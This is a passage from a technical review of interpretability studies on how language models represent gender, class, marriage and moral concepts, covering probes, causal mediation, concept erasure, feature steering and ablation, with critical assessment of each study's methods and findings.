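| OLMo | Male | 1.5% | 10.5% |
| OLMo | High or low SES | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Stereotyped topics clearly changed the gender readings in Gemma and Llama. Gemma's probe is unreliable on long conversations, though. On neutral topics the correct output is "no information", but the probe still gave a gender about 96% of the time. I would expect a probe trained on one-line greetings to be less accurate after six rounds of chat. Changes in its readings are better evidence than their absolute values.

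OLMo's zeros are also misleading. Neplenbroek and colleagues checked which gender the model assigned the highest probability after the words "I think the gender of this user is". It was "female" in 74.4% of conversations on stereotypically female topics, compared with 16.4% on neutral ones, but the probe detected no change. The information was evidently available to the model in a form that a probe trained on explicit statements missed.

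In another set of conversations, users stated their gender and then brought up topics associated with a different one. When a woman discussed stereotypically male topics, Llama's probe labelled her male 38.6% of the time. When a man discussed stereotypically female topics, Gemma's probe labelled him female 41.4% of the time. The probes labelled these users correctly far more often when the topics were neutral. Ideally, a model would retain the gender a user stated, and steering towards that gender largely restored it.

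Users would rarely notice any of this by asking directly. When users who had not stated a gender asked "What is my gender?", the models never answered with the stereotyped one. But after the conflicting conversations, Gemma mentioned only the stereotyped gender in 7.8% to 26.3% of its answers to indirect requests, such as one for a story about the user's favorite hobby.

### Three things called gender

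A gender probe may detect grammar, the meaning of words or a stereotype. In languages such as French, nouns have a grammatical gender, and the word for "table" is feminine. A probe trained on French nouns could learn which article they take without learning anything about women. The gender studies above use English, where this problem hardly arises.

Neplenbroek and colleagues trained their probe on words that are gendered by definition, such as "wife" and "uncle". The probe also responds to hobbies, which shows that these words and stereotypes are connected inside the model. A user who likes clothing design hasn't definitely revealed their gender, so any shift towards "female" must come from an association. Word vectors contain similar associations, so the shift alone doesn't show that the model has formed a judgement about this particular user.

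The dashboard probe was trained on conversations that could contain both gendered words and stereotypes, so its 94% result doesn't show which of the two it relies on. To separate them, one could train a probe on gendered words and test it on stereotypes, as Neplenbroek and colleagues did, and also do the reverse.

### Class, mostly as income

Neplenbroek and colleagues trained their probe for socioeconomic status on ten descriptions, all of which contain the word "income". A probe could separate these by distinguishing "high income" from "low income", so it might not respond to an expensive education, a working-class accent or an inherited title. Chen and colleagues used the labels lower, middle and upper, and treated education as a separate attribute, but their probe learned from the topics that models brought up when role-playing such users.

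Neither study tested whether income phrases and class labels produce the same probe reading. One could train a probe on "a person with low income" and test it on "a working-class person", then add cases where income and class differ, such as a well-paid plumber and a poor aristocrat. If the probe failed to transfer, that would suggest it detects income rather than class in the wider sense.

When users told OLMo they had a low income and then discussed topics associated with high SES, the probe's accuracy fell to 49.5%, from 86.7% with neutral topics. The probe never labelled these users high-SES, so its readings must have moved to "no information". Llama behaved similarly when a high-income user discussed topics associated with low SES. In these two models, then, tastes and traits weakened the reading for income without reversing it. The models may represent income and lifestyle separately,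 or the chosen items may have been weak clues. For instance, laziness was one of the traits meant to suggest low SES, but that association is a prejudice about poor people, and laziness gives hardly any information about someone's income.

A keyword count can also miss differences in the answers. All three models rarely mentioned socioeconomic status (SES) outright, but Llama in particular suggested "high-end options" to high-SES users and "budget-friendly" ones to low-SES users.

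### Marriage and family

Ten of the 17 female and male descriptions in the study by Neplenbroek and colleagues are family roles, such as "a daughter", "a father" and "a wife". Their probe sorts these by gender, so it can't show whether the model distinguishes a wife from an unmarried woman. Probes for marital status, spouses' roles or the assumption that couples are heterosexual appear to be rare or missing. The available work on marriage mostly examines what models write.

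The heterosexual default in that writing can be very strong. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) had Claude write about a nurse 201 times under each of several conditions. With no further prompting, the average score was 0.99 for heterosexual relationships and 0.00 for same-sex ones. Starting the text with "her partner" made almost no difference. Starting it with "his partner", which makes the nurse a man, raised the same-sex score to 0.20 and lowered the heterosexual score to 0.68.

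The assumption can also alter facts in a text. *ProText* (2026) describes a GPT model that rewrote a passage about Eli Thompson cooking dinner for "the husband" and changed the phrase to "her husband". This changed Eli's gender, apparently to make the couple a man and a woman. In South Asian languages, *Purdah and Patriarchy* (2025) measured bias in texts about people of different marital status. Texts about married people had the highest bias scores, often because of positive associations, while associations for single people were more negative. The study concludes that models praise marriage and stigmatize unmarried people, especially women.

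A probe could help explain these outputs by testing whether the hidden state at "Eli" already leans female once the model has processed "husband", or whether the change comes only when the model writes "her". *On the Influence of Gender and Race in Romantic Relationship Prediction* (2024) swaps the names in a dialogue and checks whether this changes a model's prediction of a romance. A probing study could start with the same pairs of dialogues, which differ only in the names. It would need same-sex and different-sex couples, both married and unmarried, or the probe might learn the gender of the names instead of the relationship.

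### Duty and the moral foundations

The work closest to duty is on Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty added in later versions. Loyalty and authority are the most similar to duty, though a daughter's duty to a sick parent could equally involve care.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They averaged each model's hidden states over short scenarios about each moral foundation, then subtracted the average for other scenarios to get one direction per foundation. As a control, they used breaches of social convention, which are improper but not immoral.

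Yu and colleagues then measured Reddit posts along these directions. People had labelled the posts by foundation, but the models received only the text. The researchers report that the directions separated the posts in line with the human labels. This is a better test than holding out a few scenarios, because real posts differ from the original scenarios in style and subject. Shared vocabulary could still explain the result, since a scenario and a post about betrayal may both mention friends, secrets and lies.

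*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examines how the moral foundations relate to each other in three smaller OLMo models. Each probe learned to distinguish sentences about one foundation from neutral sentences of similar length, structure and topic. The probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts, so they are distinct but share a component. Reblitz-Richardson interprets this component as moral but acknowledges that it could be emotional charge, which the non-moral concepts may lack.

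The probes were trained and tested on little data. Each had 2,049 parameters and only 64 training sentences, so it could have fitted almost any labels on those sentences. The test sets had 16 sentences per foundation, so a single mistake changes the accuracy by about six percentage points.

Moral Foundations Theory predicts that loyalty, authority and sanctity form one group and care, fairness and liberty another. Reblitz-Richardson found no evidence of this grouping, and the most consistent pairing, care with sanctity, takes one foundation from each group. But the statistical test had little chance of detecting the grouping. Six foundations can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect match would have a one-in-ten probability of arising by chance. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the models treat loyalty and authority as related.

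Dilemmas are closer to the way duty appears in novels, where it usually conflicts with something else. Reblitz-Richardson had Claude write 20 dilemmas for each pair of foundations, including one about a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. Probes distinguished them from neutral sentences with 94.2% accuracy. Each probe's direction partly combined the directions of the two foundations involved, but most of it was something else. Reblitz-Richardson interprets the remainder as the conflict itself, but with only 20 scenarios per pair, it could also include settings and words those scenarios happen to share.

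That possibility is worth taking seriously because word vectors could classify the emotion stories, even though the stories never named the emotion. Running the same baseline on the moral sentences would take little work. A probe for family duty would also need pairs of sentences that differ only in the family tie, such as "She refused to visit her dying father" and "She refused to visit her dying neighbor."

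## Changing the internals to see what the output does

A probe for family duty could work perfectly even if the model never uses the information it detects. To find out whether the model uses it, a researcher has to change the hidden states and see whether the answer changes. This is easy to test because a researcher can run the same sentence twice, changing one number in the hidden states the second time, and any difference in the output must come from that change. In a drug trial, nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

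### Giving "nurse" the activations of "man"

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) traced gender through GPT-2, a family of OpenAI models from 2019, in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. Causal mediation analysis separates the routes by which a cause produces its effect. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, they take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects their disease. The drug then affects the disease both directly and indirectly, through the aspirin. Vig and colleagues treated small parts of the model as the intermediate step, like the aspirin in this example.

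After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. The total effect of changing the word is the relative change in this ratio, $y$:

$$\mathrm{TE} = \frac{y(\text{man})}{y(\text{nurse})} - 1 = \frac{13.1}{0.14} - 1 \approx 92.6$$

To measure the indirect effect through one neuron, meaning a single number in a hidden state, they kept the sentence about the nurse but gave that neuron the value it has when the word is "man". If this doubled the ratio from 0.14 to 0.28, the indirect effect would be 1. To measure the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" and held the neuron at its value for "nurse".

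They ran this on 2,873 sentences about professions. In the small version of GPT-2, changing about 4% of the neurons was enough to match the effect of changing all of them, and more than half of these neurons were in the initial word list or the first layer. Changing neurons one at a time did very little. Their separate effects added up to 4.0, while changing all of them together had an effect of 112.3. Some of this gap is expected because the effect is based on a ratio. If ten neurons each doubled the ratio, their separate effects would add up to 10, but together they would multiply it by 1,024. Vig and colleagues report that their findings also hold with other measures.

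They also studied attention heads, the parallel units that make up a model's attention component. They used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which could continue with "was caring", making "she" the nurse, or "was screaming", making "she" the farmer. In the small GPT-2, changing ten of the 144 heads was enough to match the effect of changing them all, and the first six chosen were in two middle layers. The heads mostly worked independently, so their separate effects added up to roughly the effect of changing them together.

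A copy of the small model with random parameters had a total effect of only 0.12 on the profession sentences, so training produced the bias. The influential neurons may not store a stereotype about nurses, though. The replacement values came from "man", a word that is male by definition, and a neuron that carries the definition of "man" would shift the pronoun even if it had nothing to do with nursing. Most of the influential neurons were in the layers closest to the input word, which fits this reading. The locations may not carry over to other models. *What Changed?* (2022), a follow-up on models that researchers had debiased or trained further, also found the neuron effects concentrated in the first two layers, but the layers with the most influential attention heads varied between models.

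### Erasing a concept

Concept erasure methods try to delete a concept from the hidden states. The simplest removes a single direction, as hard debiasing did with word vectors. Gonen and Goldberg showed that this leaves much of the gender information in place. Later methods use labelled examples to find and remove all the information about the concept that a linear probe could use.

If erasure makes the average hidden state of the female examples identical to that of the male examples, a linear probe trained on those examples can't achieve a lower training loss than one that ignores the hidden state and always gives the same probability. This is a much stronger guarantee than a researcher gets by removing one direction picked using a list of word pairs.

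The guarantee covers only linear ways of reading the hidden states. If the female examples now have the values 1 and −1 and the male examples 0.5 and −0.5, both averages are zero, but the absolute values still separate the groups perfectly. The later layers of a language model are nonlinear, so they might separate the groups this way too. The guarantee also applies only to the layer and the kind of text the researcher used, and the model may compute gender again from other words in the sentence.

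If every woman in the labelled data is a nurse and every man is a professor, a method that erases gender will also erase profession. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sparse Feature Circuits* that erasure methods, including the well-known LEACE, need data in which the unwanted concept and the wanted one don't always occur together. They designed their own method for cases where no such data exists.

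### Taking gender out of a classifier of professions

Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using short professional biographies. The classifier was a linear probe on the hidden states of a language model, either the tiny Pythia-70M or Google's Gemma-2-2B. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could do equally well by learning either profession or gender. The researchers then tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

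SHIFT has a person inspect the features behind the classifier's decisions. The researchers first estimated how much the classifier's score would change if they set each sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature to zero, which gave 67 influential features in Pythia and 46 in Gemma. They then looked at the texts that activated each feature and judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant to profession, for example because a feature promoted female words in biographies of women. They ablated these features and, as an optional last step, retrained the classifier on the same one-sided data.

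| | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| After ablation | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| After ablation and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 50.6% | 93.1% |

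The "gender" columns show how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups. The original classifiers had mostly learned gender. After ablation and retraining, they were about as good as classifiers trained on balanced data. Ablating the same number of random features changed almost nothing, which is good evidence that the improvement came from ablating the chosen features rather than from disturbing the model in general.

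This was an easy test, though. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, repeats the Pythia experiment but ablates only the ten features that read the input words, before any layer has run. This gives 85.6% accuracy on profession, nearly as high as with all 55 ablated. Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Ms" from the biographies, without an SAE, gives 93.7% with a probe on an early layer. The post criticizes the dataset more than the method. In the terms used for word vectors, most of what SHIFT removed here was factual gender, which is explicit in words like "she". A classifier that preferred men because of their hobbies or the tone of their references would be a harder test.

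In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025), Shan and Mueller tried to remove stereotypes while keeping factual gender. They asked Gemma-2-9B to match names to a gender or race, where there is a reasonable answer, and to match professions to a gender or race, where there isn't one. They ranked SAE features by how strongly each one influenced the answer and, separately, by how closely its activation followed the group. Ablating influential features reduced gender and racial stereotyping of professions and left the model's accuracy on names intact. In one case, removing features chosen on the gender-and-name task reduced the skew in professions by 6% and slightly improved accuracy on names. This result is more encouraging than that of Limisiewicz and colleagues, whose edits to Llama models weakened both factual and stereotypical gender, but the reduction in skew is small.

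Shan and Mueller got different results for education, the closest of their tasks to class. They asked the model what level of education each profession requires and compared its answers with American labor statistics. Ablating the most influential features made the answers less accurate overall, because the model fell back on a default. Removing features that merely correlated with education level worked better. A method that works for gender may therefore do harm when applied to class.

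### Turning bias features up and down

Templeton and colleagues showed with single examples that a feature for gender imbalance in jobs could change the pronoun Claude chose for a nurse. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes a systematic test on the same model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers picked 29 features related to bias and politics, steered each at strengths from −20 to 20, and measured the model's general knowledge and bias scores. The main bias test was BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. Often the model must either assume a stereotype or decline to choose.

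Steering at strengths between −5 and 5 did little damage to the model's general knowledge, but beyond that range, accuracy fell sharply for all 29 features. The *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus, 2024) includes sample answers that show the damage. For example, when asked to complete a sentence about a nurse, the model steered at a strength of 12 produced a rambling comment about men in elementary teaching.

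Within the safe range, the features often affected the output in ways their labels didn't suggest. Raising "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 *increased* the gender bias score by 10%. It increased the age bias score by 13%, although the feature doesn't particularly respond to text about age. A feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a feature about immigrants taking jobs. According to Anthropic, this happens because the researchers chose and labelled features by the texts that activate them, which don't necessarily match the features' effects on the output. The novel study by Mahran and Simbeck also labelled features by what activates them, so its "marriage" features might affect the text the model writes quite differently from what their label suggests.

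Features for neutrality and for presenting multiple perspectives reduced bias across all nine categories in BBQ, including socioeconomic status (SES). At a strength of 5, the multiple-perspectives feature lowered the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7%. Neither kind of feature is specific to a group, so they may have made the model more willing to decline a question, which would lower its BBQ bias scores without changing its associations. Instructions in the prompt shifted the political answers about as much as steering did, with similar side effects.

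One of the 29 features covers attitudes to working mothers and women's responsibilities at home, the closest any of these experiments comes to family duty. None of the features is about class.

### Stereotyped answers in four languages

*Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) applies probes, estimates of influence and ablation to the same three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The questions come from MBBQ, a translated version of BBQ, and are in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish. They cover age, disability, gender identity, physical appearance, socioeconomic status and sexual orientation.

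In one question, a grandfather and his grandson are trying to book a cab on a phone, and the model has to say who was not comfortable using the phone. Without more information, the right answer is that one can't tell. Llama gave that answer in Turkish but answered "grandfather" in English, Spanish and Dutch. When an extra sentence said the grandson was struggling with the app, Llama still chose the grandfather in Dutch.

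For the probes, Tumurchuluun and colleagues used only questions with such an extra sentence. They made two versions of each, one ending in the correct answer ("grandson") and one in the stereotyped answer ("grandfather"), and averaged the hidden states over the whole text. They then trained a probe at each layer to tell the versions apart and scored it by macro-F1, which balances precision and recall and counts both answers equally. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored just under 0.5. The scores peaked at 0.845 in Llama, at layer 15 of 32, and at about 0.9 in the other two models, also in the middle layers. OLMo-7B, a mainly English model, reached 0.757 in English but only 0.556 on average in the other three languages.

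SES had the highest scores of the six categories, and sexual orientation the lowest. Both versions of an SES question mention the same richer and poorer people, so the probe has to recognize which *answer* goes with the stereotype. It could do this well just because the SES questions had more regular wording. High scores therefore don't prove that the models represent class especially clearly. Detecting class would require training a probe on descriptions of richer and poorer people, as Neplenbroek and colleagues did with income.

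The shuffled labels don't rule out such shortcuts. Benchmarks like this one also contain many questions built from the same template, and the scores will be too high if near-copies of a question ended up in both the training and test sets.

### Attribution patching

The direct way to measure a layer's influence is to run the model on two inputs, copy the layer's hidden state from one run into the other, and see how the answer changes. This is called activation patching, and it needs a separate run for every layer, feature or neuron. Attribution patching replaces all these runs with an estimate. Tumurchuluun and colleagues ran the model on a "clean" input that should lead to the correct answer and on a "corrupted" one that should lead to the stereotype. The attribution for layer $\ell$ is

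$$\mathrm{Attr}(\ell) \approx \nabla_{a_\ell^{\text{corr}}} m \cdot \left(a_\ell^{\text{clean}} - a_\ell^{\text{corr}}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the margin, the model's score for the correct option minus its score for the strongest rival, and $a_\ell$ is the hidden state in each run. The gradient, $\nabla m$, gives the change in the margin for a tiny increase in each number of the hidden state. Multiplying it by the difference between the two runs' hidden states gives the expected change in the margin from a full swap.

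Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, and the margin in the corrupted run is −1, so the stereotyped answer scores higher. If the gradient is (0.5, 0.25) and the clean state differs from the corrupted one by (2, 4), the attribution is 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 2. Copying in the clean hidden state should raise the margin from −1 to 1, so the correct answer would score higher.

The estimate assumes that the margin changes at a constant rate from one hidden state to the other. Marks and colleagues compared such estimates with real swaps and found them accurate for most SAE features, but too low in the earliest layers. They corrected this by averaging the gradient over ten steps between the two states, a method called integrated gradients, which takes more compute.

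### The gap between decoding and influence

In all three models, attribution was highest at the final layer. The probe's best layer came much earlier, by 53% of the model's depth in Llama, 48% in Gemma and 36% in Qwen. Tumurchuluun and colleagues conclude that researchers need to measure decodability and influence separately, because the layer where a stereotype is easiest to read is not the layer that most influences the answer.

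That conclusion is sound, but the size of the gap is less informative than it appears. The model computes its next word from the last hidden state alone, so a swap at the final layer replaces everything that determines the answer. Almost any property would have its peak influence there, which makes the 36–53% just the distance from the probe's best layer to the end of the model. Attribution patching also tends to underestimate the influence of early layers, which would push the peak later.

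The stereotype's influence on the answer, measured by attribution, first became detectable at layer 11 in Llama and layer 17 in the other two models, in each case before the probe's best layer. The stereotype is therefore already affecting the answer while it is still becoming easier to decode. Tumurchuluun and colleagues say that they compare peaks, not starting points, but their summary figure describes the information as decodable well before it shapes the output.

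### Class labels and kinship roles

They next looked for the SAE features involved, using four ready-made sets of SAEs. For each question, they compared a feature's activation on the stereotyped answer ("grandfather") with its activation on the alternative ("grandson"), and kept the three features with the largest difference for each category, layer and component. This gave 1,741 features from Llama-Scope, a set trained on English text for Llama. A public database had labels for 139 of them, and 123 of those labels matched the category the feature was selected for.

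Of the labelled features, 38 relate to gender identity, including 14 for group nouns such as "women" and "men", 12 for kinship and family roles such as "mother" and "father", and eight for pronouns. Only eight relate to SES. Five of these respond to class labels, such as "working", "middle" and "upper", and two to affordability and labor. The SES features cover a little more than income, which is mostly what earlier probes had tested, but they still reflect the vocabulary of class and not accents, schools or manners.

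The labels match the categories well partly because of how the features were selected. A feature that responds to the word "grandfather" and not to "grandson" will pass the selection even if it is unrelated to any belief about old people and phones. The kinship family could consist mostly of such features. The selection is a sensible way to find candidates, but only ablation can show which of them affect a stereotype.

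### What ablating the features did

For this step they used a different benchmark, SHADES, in English, Spanish and Dutch. They set one feature at a time to zero and recorded the change in the model's bias score, where a negative change means less bias.

| SAE set | Model | Features active at once | Features tested | Mean change in bias | Same effect across languages | Same effect across categories |
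|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Scope | Llama | 50 of 32,768 | 535 | −0.055 | 18% | 0 |
| Gemma-Scope | Gemma | about 158 of 16,384 | 744 | −0.016 | 6% | 0 |
| Qwen-Multi | Qwen | about 26,900 of 32,768 | 702 | −0.0008 | 6% | 0 |
| Llama-Multi | Llama | about 10,800 of 32,768 | 499 | +0.0002 | 7% | 0 |

Even the strongest average is small relative to the spread of the results. In Llama-Scope, 62.5% of the effects reduced bias. About 9.6% of the Llama-Scope tests showed a statistically significant reduction, compared with 1.8% in Llama-Multi. With thousands of tests at the usual 5% threshold, about 2.5% would show a significant reduction by chance, so the Llama-Multi results show no sign of a real effect.

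The disability results show most clearly why a feature's label is an unreliable guide to its effect. Ablating the selected features raised the bias score by 0.280 on average in Llama-Scope, lowered it by 0.090 in Gemma-Scope, and had no effect in the two multilingual sets. A feature that responds to a stereotyped answer may push the model towards the stereotype or away from it, and neither the feature's layer nor the word it most resembles helped much in predicting which.

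The two sets with effects near zero are also hardly sparse. In Qwen-Multi, 82% of the features (nearly 27,000) are active at once, so removing one is unlikely to change much. Llama-Scope and Llama-Multi are applied to the same model, so the difference in their results must come from the SAEs. The multilingual results therefore don't show that stereotypes in these models have no influence on the output.

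Some of the −0.055 change in Llama-Scope could also come from the SAE's reconstruction error rather than the chosen feature. According to their formula, Tumurchuluun and colleagues replaced the hidden state with the SAE's reconstruction minus that feature, which also removed everything the SAE had failed to reconstruct. An SAE that describes each hidden state with 50 features loses more than one that uses thousands. Marks and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the unreconstructed remainder in the model. Ablating randomly chosen features in each set for comparison would show how much of the −0.055 is due to the chosen feature.

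To judge whether a feature had a stable effect, they divided the standard deviation of its effects by their average size. A feature that changed bias by −0.10, −0.12 and −0.08 in three languages would score 0.16, well under their limit of 0.5, while one that changed it by −0.10, 0 and 0.10 would score about 1.2. By this standard, between 6% and 18% of features worked similarly across languages, and none worked similarly across social categories. The second result is unsurprising because each feature was chosen for a single category, and there is little reason to expect a pronoun feature to have the same effect on stereotypes about body weight. Still, none of these candidates is a general "stereotype" feature that could be switched off.

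### Asking the model to think first

Users can't ablate a model's features, but they can ask it to reason before it answers, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) tested whether this reduces gender bias in five open models and whether it changes their internals. They used ambiguous multiple-choice questions, so the correct answer was always that one can't tell.

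Reasoning improved accuracy in some models and reduced it in others. On BBQ, correct responses rose from 43% to 76% for Llama3-8B and from 64% to 95% for Mistral-7B. On a set of questions combining gender with socioeconomic status, correct responses fell from 85% to 68% for QwQ, a model trained specifically to reason.

Pearman and colleagues first measured how much each attention head in three of the models attended to the stereotyped option compared with the opposite one. Certain clusters of heads attended more to whichever option the model chose. Chain-of-thought prompting made attention more balanced overall but didn't reliably suppress these clusters.

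They then trained probes to predict from the hidden states whether the model would choose the stereotyped answer, its opposite or neither. Most probes did well, in layers with and without biased attention, and reasoning had no consistent effect on their accuracy. Pearman and colleagues take this to mean that gender bias remains in the hidden states and that the improvement is superficial.

The evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Even a completely fair model would presumably have hidden states that predict its answers, because a model that is about to answer "can't tell" must carry some trace of that decision, which a probe can pick up. Pearman and colleagues observed attention and hidden states but changed neither, so they can't tell whether the clusters of heads cause the stereotyped answers or merely accompany them. The obvious next experiment would be to swap the heads'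 activations between two questions, as Vig and colleagues did with GPT-2.

Their analysis of the reasoning itself is more informative. They labelled 257 chains of reasoning by hand and used these to train classifiers that labelled another 27,308. Chains that ended in a biased answer were about as logically coherent as those that didn't. An explicit statement that the question lacked the necessary information was associated with a correct response.

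### What an intervention can miss

Ablation underestimates a concept's role if the model has a backup. If a model writes "she" whenever either of two features is active, removing only one changes nothing. A researcher who tests them one at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though removing both would change every pronoun. Tumurchuluun and colleagues tested features individually and acknowledge that their method doesn't account for this. The error can be large. The separate effects of the neurons Vig and colleagues studied came to less than 4% of their joint effect. Testing features in groups helps, but there are far too many possible groups to try them all.

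Steering has the opposite weakness, because it can produce effects that never occur in normal use. Adding a large multiple of a direction may put the model in a state that no sentence would produce, which Anthropic compares to an "ungrammatical" one. As an alternative, it suggests rescaling only features that are already active. Shan and Mueller argue that setting an SAE feature to zero is reasonable, unlike zeroing a raw number in a hidden state, but only if the SAE is well trained.

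The choice of layer matters too. *Shifting Perspectives* (2025) builds steering directions for eight kinds of bias from 300 examples each, and applies each direction at the layer where the groups are easiest to separate. That layer may not be the one where steering changes the output most, so testing several layers directly would be safer. *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2025) avoids hand-labelled examples by weighting texts according to the probabilities the model assigns, and reports that steering along the resulting gender direction reduces bias.

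Finally, an intervention shows effects only on the output the researcher measures, which in these experiments was usually a pronoun, a profession or a multiple-choice answer. A direction that has no effect on whether a model writes "he" or "she" could still change the advice the model gives to a wife who earns more than her husband or, if the direction represents competence, the score it gives a job applicant.

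## Comparing internals and outputs in the same model

Hiring decisions allow a more direct comparison than pronouns, because a researcher can measure both the model's hidden states and its decisions. She gives the model two applications that differ only in the applicant's name, compares the hidden states along a direction that should matter for the decision, and then compares the decisions. The hidden states may differ while the decisions stay the same, or the other way round. Several recent studies measure both, and most report some mismatch. How much a mismatch means depends largely on how sensitive each measurement is.

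### A direction for expertise

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for a direction that represents how expert a user is. They wrote some sentences in the voice of an expert ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") and some in the voice of a novice ("I'm just starting to learn about this topic"). The expertise direction is the average hidden state for the first set minus the average for the second:

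$$\mathbf{e} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{expert}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{novice}}$$

To score a new prompt $C$, they took the hidden state of its last token and measured how far it lies along this direction:

$$E(C) = \mathbf{h}_{|C|} \cdot \frac{\mathbf{e}}{\lVert \mathbf{e} \rVert}$$

Suppose each hidden state has two numbers, and the expert average is (3, 5) while the novice average is (0, 1). The direction is the difference, (3, 4), which has length 5. A prompt whose last hidden state is (2, 1) scores (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 2.

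For the prompts, GPT-5 wrote 100 questions that people in each of 20 common occupations might ask at work. Each question was followed by a statement about the user, such as "For reference, I'm a woman", sometimes with an occupation as well. Fuentes and Mueller count profession, education and being an adult or a child as relevant to expertise, but not gender, race or SES, so they define any effect of gender, race or SES on the score as bias. SES again means income, with the labels "high income" and "low income".

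The output measure was the reading level of the answers, calculated as the average of two standard formulas. One uses the length of sentences and words, and the other uses sentence length and the share of unfamiliar words. On news articles that editors had rewritten for learners of English, the measure averaged 8.8 for the elementary versions and 10.7 for the advanced ones, so it does reflect difficulty. It is still crude, because two answers can have the same reading level even if one recommends applying for promotion and the other recommends asking a supervisor for help.

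The expertise score passed some basic checks in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. In nearly every profession, it was higher for users whose occupation matched the question, and it was higher for adults than for children. Steering towards expertise raised the reading level of the answers, and steering away from it lowered the level.

The score also varied with attributes that should not matter. Gemma-2-2B gave higher scores to White and Black users than to Hispanic and Asian ones. Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to low-income, Hispanic and Black users, and it scored White men considerably lower than Black and Hispanic women. These patterns don't look like the usual stereotypes about competence. Reading level varied much less. It hardly changed with gender or race, apart from a small, consistent gap in favor of Asian users, but high-income users got more complex answers in most professions.

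The SES result fits poorly with the idea that the expertise score drives reading level. In Gemma-2-9B, low-income users had high expertise scores, yet Fuentes and Mueller report that high-income users got answers at a higher reading level across models. Something other than the expertise direction must therefore produce the gap in that model. It is also unclear whether simpler answers harm anyone, since a plain answer about tax or medication may well be better.

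The paper is inconsistent about whether gender and race affect expertise scores. According to the main text, the scores respond to both, but the caption of the figure that shows them reports no significant differences between gender or race groups. The caption might refer only to reading level, which the figure also shows, but this is unclear. Until someone resolves this, the evidence that gender affects the internal score in these models is weaker than the paper's summary suggests.

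Almost any change of wording will move a hidden state a little, and with 2,000 questions per group even a tiny shift can be statistically significant. Comparing "I'm a woman" with "I'm left-handed" or "I'm tall" would show how much the score moves for non-social reasons. Expressing both measures in the same units, for example as a fraction of the gap between adults and children, would also help show whether the internal score really varies more than the answers do or is just more sensitive.

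### Hiring rates under steering

Fuentes and Mueller then tested whether the same direction affects the models' hiring decisions. They gave each model 111 résumés for an IT job, each in four versions with names that suggested a Black or White man or woman, and asked for a yes or no. They built a second direction from pairs of résumés that were relevant or irrelevant to a job. The table shows the percentage of applicants each model accepted when the researchers pushed its hidden states up or down each direction.

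| Model | Direction | Pushed up | No steering | Pushed down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Expertise | 74.6 | 49.6 | 24.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Expertise | 78.4 | 78.4 | 52.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | Expertise | 98.9 | 95.3 | 41.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Résumé relevance | 50.7 | 48.9 | 39.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Résumé relevance | 81.1 | 78.2 | 71.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | Résumé relevance | 100.0 | 95.3 | 2.7 |

Steering clearly changes decisions, but pushing Gemma-2-9B towards expertise had no effect. The second direction had an advantage because Fuentes and Mueller chose its layer and token position by testing where steering most favored "Yes" on 20 prompts from the same IT résumés.

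Without steering, hiring rates didn't differ significantly between groups. In Gemma-2-2B they ranged from 46.9% for Black women to 50.5% for Black men, a difference of four résumés. The appendix also reports no significant group differences in expertise scores for either direction, although the main text presents the result as another case of hidden differences that don't appear in the output. So in the hiring task the internals and outputs mostly agree, and neither shows a clear bias. The one gap that stands out is in Gemma-2-9B, where résumés with Black names averaged about 16.0 on the résumé direction and those with White names about 15.4.

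### How hard the researchers pushed

The argument from steering to hidden bias is incomplete. Steering shows that a large shift along the expertise direction changes hiring decisions. To conclude that demographic differences along this direction are dangerous, researchers would also have to show that a shift the size of those differences changes decisions.

Since $\mathbf{e}$ is the gap between the expert and novice averages, an average expert sentence scores one length of $\mathbf{e}$ above an average novice sentence. For Gemma-2-2B, Fuentes and Mueller settled on adding or subtracting five times $\mathbf{e}$, which moves the score by five times that gap. In the toy example, where $\mathbf{e}$ has length 5, the score would move by 25 points.

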